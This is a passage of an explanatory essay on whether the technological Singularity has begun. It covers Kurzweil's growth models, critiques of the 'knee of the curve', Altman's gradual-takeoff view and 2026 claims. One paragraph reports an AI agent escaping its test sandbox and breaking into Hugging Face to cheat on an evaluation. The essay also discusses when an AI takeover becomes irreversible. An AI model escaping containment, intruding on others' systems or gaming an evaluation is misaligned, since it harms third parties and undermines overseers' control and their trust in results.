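Intel can ignore the oxen because making chips does not depend on them. A slow activity holds back a fast one only if the fast one needs it, as when a software project needs both computers and programmers. Kurzweil estimated that computers doubled in power for the same price every year, while programmers took six years to double their productivity. Suppose a project needs ten months of computing and ten months of programming. Twelve years later, the computing takes about two hours and the programming two and a half months. The project is only eight times as fast, although the computers are 4,096 times as fast, and from then on it speeds up no faster than the programmers do.

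This also suggests how a surge could start and end. If AI did the programming in a day, the project would speed up enormously until another slow step, such as testing the product on customers, limited its pace. More admitted that he had no formal model of such bottlenecks and that they might cause a delay of two years or twenty. Kurzweil's better reply was that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, and that organisations unable to change will lose out to those that can. But courts, regulators and hospitals face less competitive pressure, and many new technologies have to pass through them.

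In Kurzweil's basic model, the power of computers rises in proportion to knowledge, and growth is exponential. If spending on computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge. The equation becomes W′ = W² + 1, where W is knowledge, and W reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil attributed the change to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" and supposed that growth would stop just short of infinity. He later put the limit for the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second.

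### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil often says that exponential growth starts slowly and becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve". The writer Kevin Kelly objects, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that the steep part of an exponential always seems to begin just before the chart ends. The computer scientist Ed Felten writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that exponential growth is common and does not behave unusually, and that a literal singularity would require a doubling time that shrinks to zero.

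The knee of an exponential curve moves with the end of the chart. Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and the chart is scaled so that the latest value touches the top. Wherever the chart ends, the curve is halfway up ten years before the end and a tenth of the way up 33 years before it. In the table, the knee is the point a tenth of the way up. The last column shows, for comparison, a hyperbolic quantity that reaches infinity in year 100.

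| Chart ends in year | Knee of the exponential | Last doubling, exponential | Last doubling, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Year 17 | 10 years | 50 years |
| 75 | Year 42 | 10 years | 25 years |
| 90 | Year 57 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 99 | Year 66 | 10 years | 1 year |

The knee of an exponential moves whenever someone extends the chart, so it is a product of the chart. This objection doesn't apply to the hyperbola, which does look different from one date to the next because its last doubling always took exactly as long as the time left until year 100. It doesn't apply to a change of regime either. No choice of scale could have hidden the fall in the world economy's doubling time from about 1,000 years to 15. A logarithmic scale is one way to tell the three apart, since an exponential appears as a straight line, a hyperbola bends upwards and a change of regime shows up as a kink.

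Felten thought that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on his post, Paul Christiano answered that human population had done so, with growth rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%. The doubling time therefore fell from about 70,000 years to 70. He did not expect the rise to go on forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if growth increased much further, say to 10% or 100% a year, even if nothing went to infinity.

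Kelly's objection is weaker when applied to Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the chart to the present, the line pointed to a singularity now. Kelly claimed that someone drawing it in 1800 would have found one in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart that measures time logarithmically. Kelly's claim about 1800 is also wrong if the acceleration is real rather than mostly an effect of memory. By Korotayev's formula for the same data, milestones were then coming about 110 years apart, so a chart drawn at the time would have levelled off at intervals of around a century.

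Kurzweil conceded that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects change as it grows. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network grew from ten million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape but the consequences were far greater. This is a good reply, because the number of people who might use a network does not depend on how anyone draws the chart. A smooth curve can cross an important level on a definite date, but showing that the level is important takes a separate argument. Kurzweil also agreed that the Singularity is "not a discrete event" and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past but involves no infinity.

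Kelly has since partly revised his position too. When he reissued the essay in early 2026, a reader objected that it dealt with rates of change, whereas in a phase transition the rules change even though the underlying quantity moves smoothly. Kelly admitted that he had confused the two and said a phase transition could come "any day now". He had always thought that people inside such a transition would not notice it. In his example, the first humans to speak would not have known that anything special was happening.

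### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman forecast this kind of gradual change. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He meant that people had built systems smarter than themselves in many ways, and that these systems were beginning to help with research on their successors. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people were still in charge of it. He said a second feedback loop was already running, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres. He thought a third, robots that build robots, was not far off.

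Altman expects each step to feel manageable because people get used to things quickly. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks the world will get rich fast enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He writes that progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve.

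That last argument is the objection about the knee, used as reassurance, but it doesn't prove that people can cope. If something doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large in five years and was a thirty-second of its present size five years ago. The same is true over five days if it doubles every day. Smooth growth can therefore be far too fast for anyone to keep up with. Whether people can cope depends on how the doubling time compares with the time they need to retrain, pass a law or test a drug.

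It is also unclear whether Altman expects a single exponential. He considers whether people could do a decade's research in a year, or even a month, and imagines them solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. If AI shortens the time between advances that much, the doubling time falls, and past experience of adapting becomes a poor guide.

His short-term forecasts have held up well. He predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new insights, and in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an AI model, which dealt with more than 370 open problems. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that some mathematicians grieved for the loss of human achievement and questioned the point of carrying on, while others expected to spend months or years just understanding the proofs. Most people's lives went on as before,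 so the release was a shock mainly to experts.

### Four claims that it has begun

Several prominent people said in 2026 that the Singularity had started, but they pointed to different things.

| Speaker | When | What they pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January and July | In July, recent AI advances, including an AI agent's attack on another company |
| Sam Altman | July | Superintelligence, once a distant dream, now close at hand |
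| Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | August | A surge in new businesses since January |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | October | Science speeding up until people struggle to keep pace |

More's three ideas help to sort these claims. The Collisons describe accelerating change. Clark's version is closer to a prediction horizon. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, which would be the start of an intelligence explosion. Each of them could be right about their own version without accepting the others.

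The Collisons, who called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", gave the most definite evidence. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, that sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and that the typical new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's had at the same stage. These figures all come from Stripe, which may also be gaining customers from its rivals. Census data show a smaller change, with one-person firms up 20% since 2025 and little growth in the formation of larger ones. Overall economic growth has barely been affected so far, so this looks like one of More's surges, a rapid change in one part of the economy that may or may not spread.

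The attack Musk had in mind took place in July. An agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who denied that this showed a singularity. The agent was working on a task people had given it, had set itself no goals, and could not stop OpenAI from shutting it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes a weakness in Altman's gradual version, since its supporters can treat every new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. Kurzweil's version involves a sharper break, so it would be easier to recognise and refute.

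### Gradual but irreversible

Even if Altman is right about how the change will feel, a smooth process can still pass a point of no return. For example, someone who can row at five kilometres an hour might drift down a river towards a waterfall, with the current getting faster by one kilometre an hour every hundred metres. After 500 metres the rower can no longer get back upstream, even though the water feels almost the same as it did ten metres earlier and the waterfall may be another kilometre away.

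Altman's phrase "past the event horizon" fits poorly with his essay's reassuring tone, because the metaphor implies change that is gradual but irreversible. As Kelly describes it, an object falls into a black hole steadily and predictably, but nothing that passes the horizon ever gets out.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular point" for something similar in the nineteenth century. In Transpolitica's account, his examples included a spark that sets fire to a forest and a rock balanced on a mountainside, where a deviation too small to notice decides which of two valleys the rock ends up in. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, listed in *AI Takeoff*, applied the idea to AI. The date that matters for policy is the last one on which people can still change the outcome, and it may come well before anything dramatic happens.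 Wood likewise thinks that solutions to the economic singularity will be far easier well before it arrives, because ordinary people will have lost their leverage afterwards.

Altman wants to solve the alignment problem, getting AI to act reliably on what people really want, before spreading superintelligence widely. He also expects society to make many mistakes and learn from them, but this works only if people can try again afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several developments that might prevent that, such as new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships that rely on AI. It predicts that rapid progress will force people to make many decisions about such dangers in quick succession.

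Gradual change does give people more chances to notice a problem and turn back, but how much that helps depends on whether they watch the right thing. The rower needs to know the speed of the current and can't judge it by the view from the boat. With AI, people need to watch how easily they could still stop or replace the systems they use. OpenAI could shut down the agent that attacked Hugging Face, so that case was reversible. It would be harder to switch off AI in a hospital or a bank after the staff who knew how to do the work had left, even if each departure had seemed manageable at the time.
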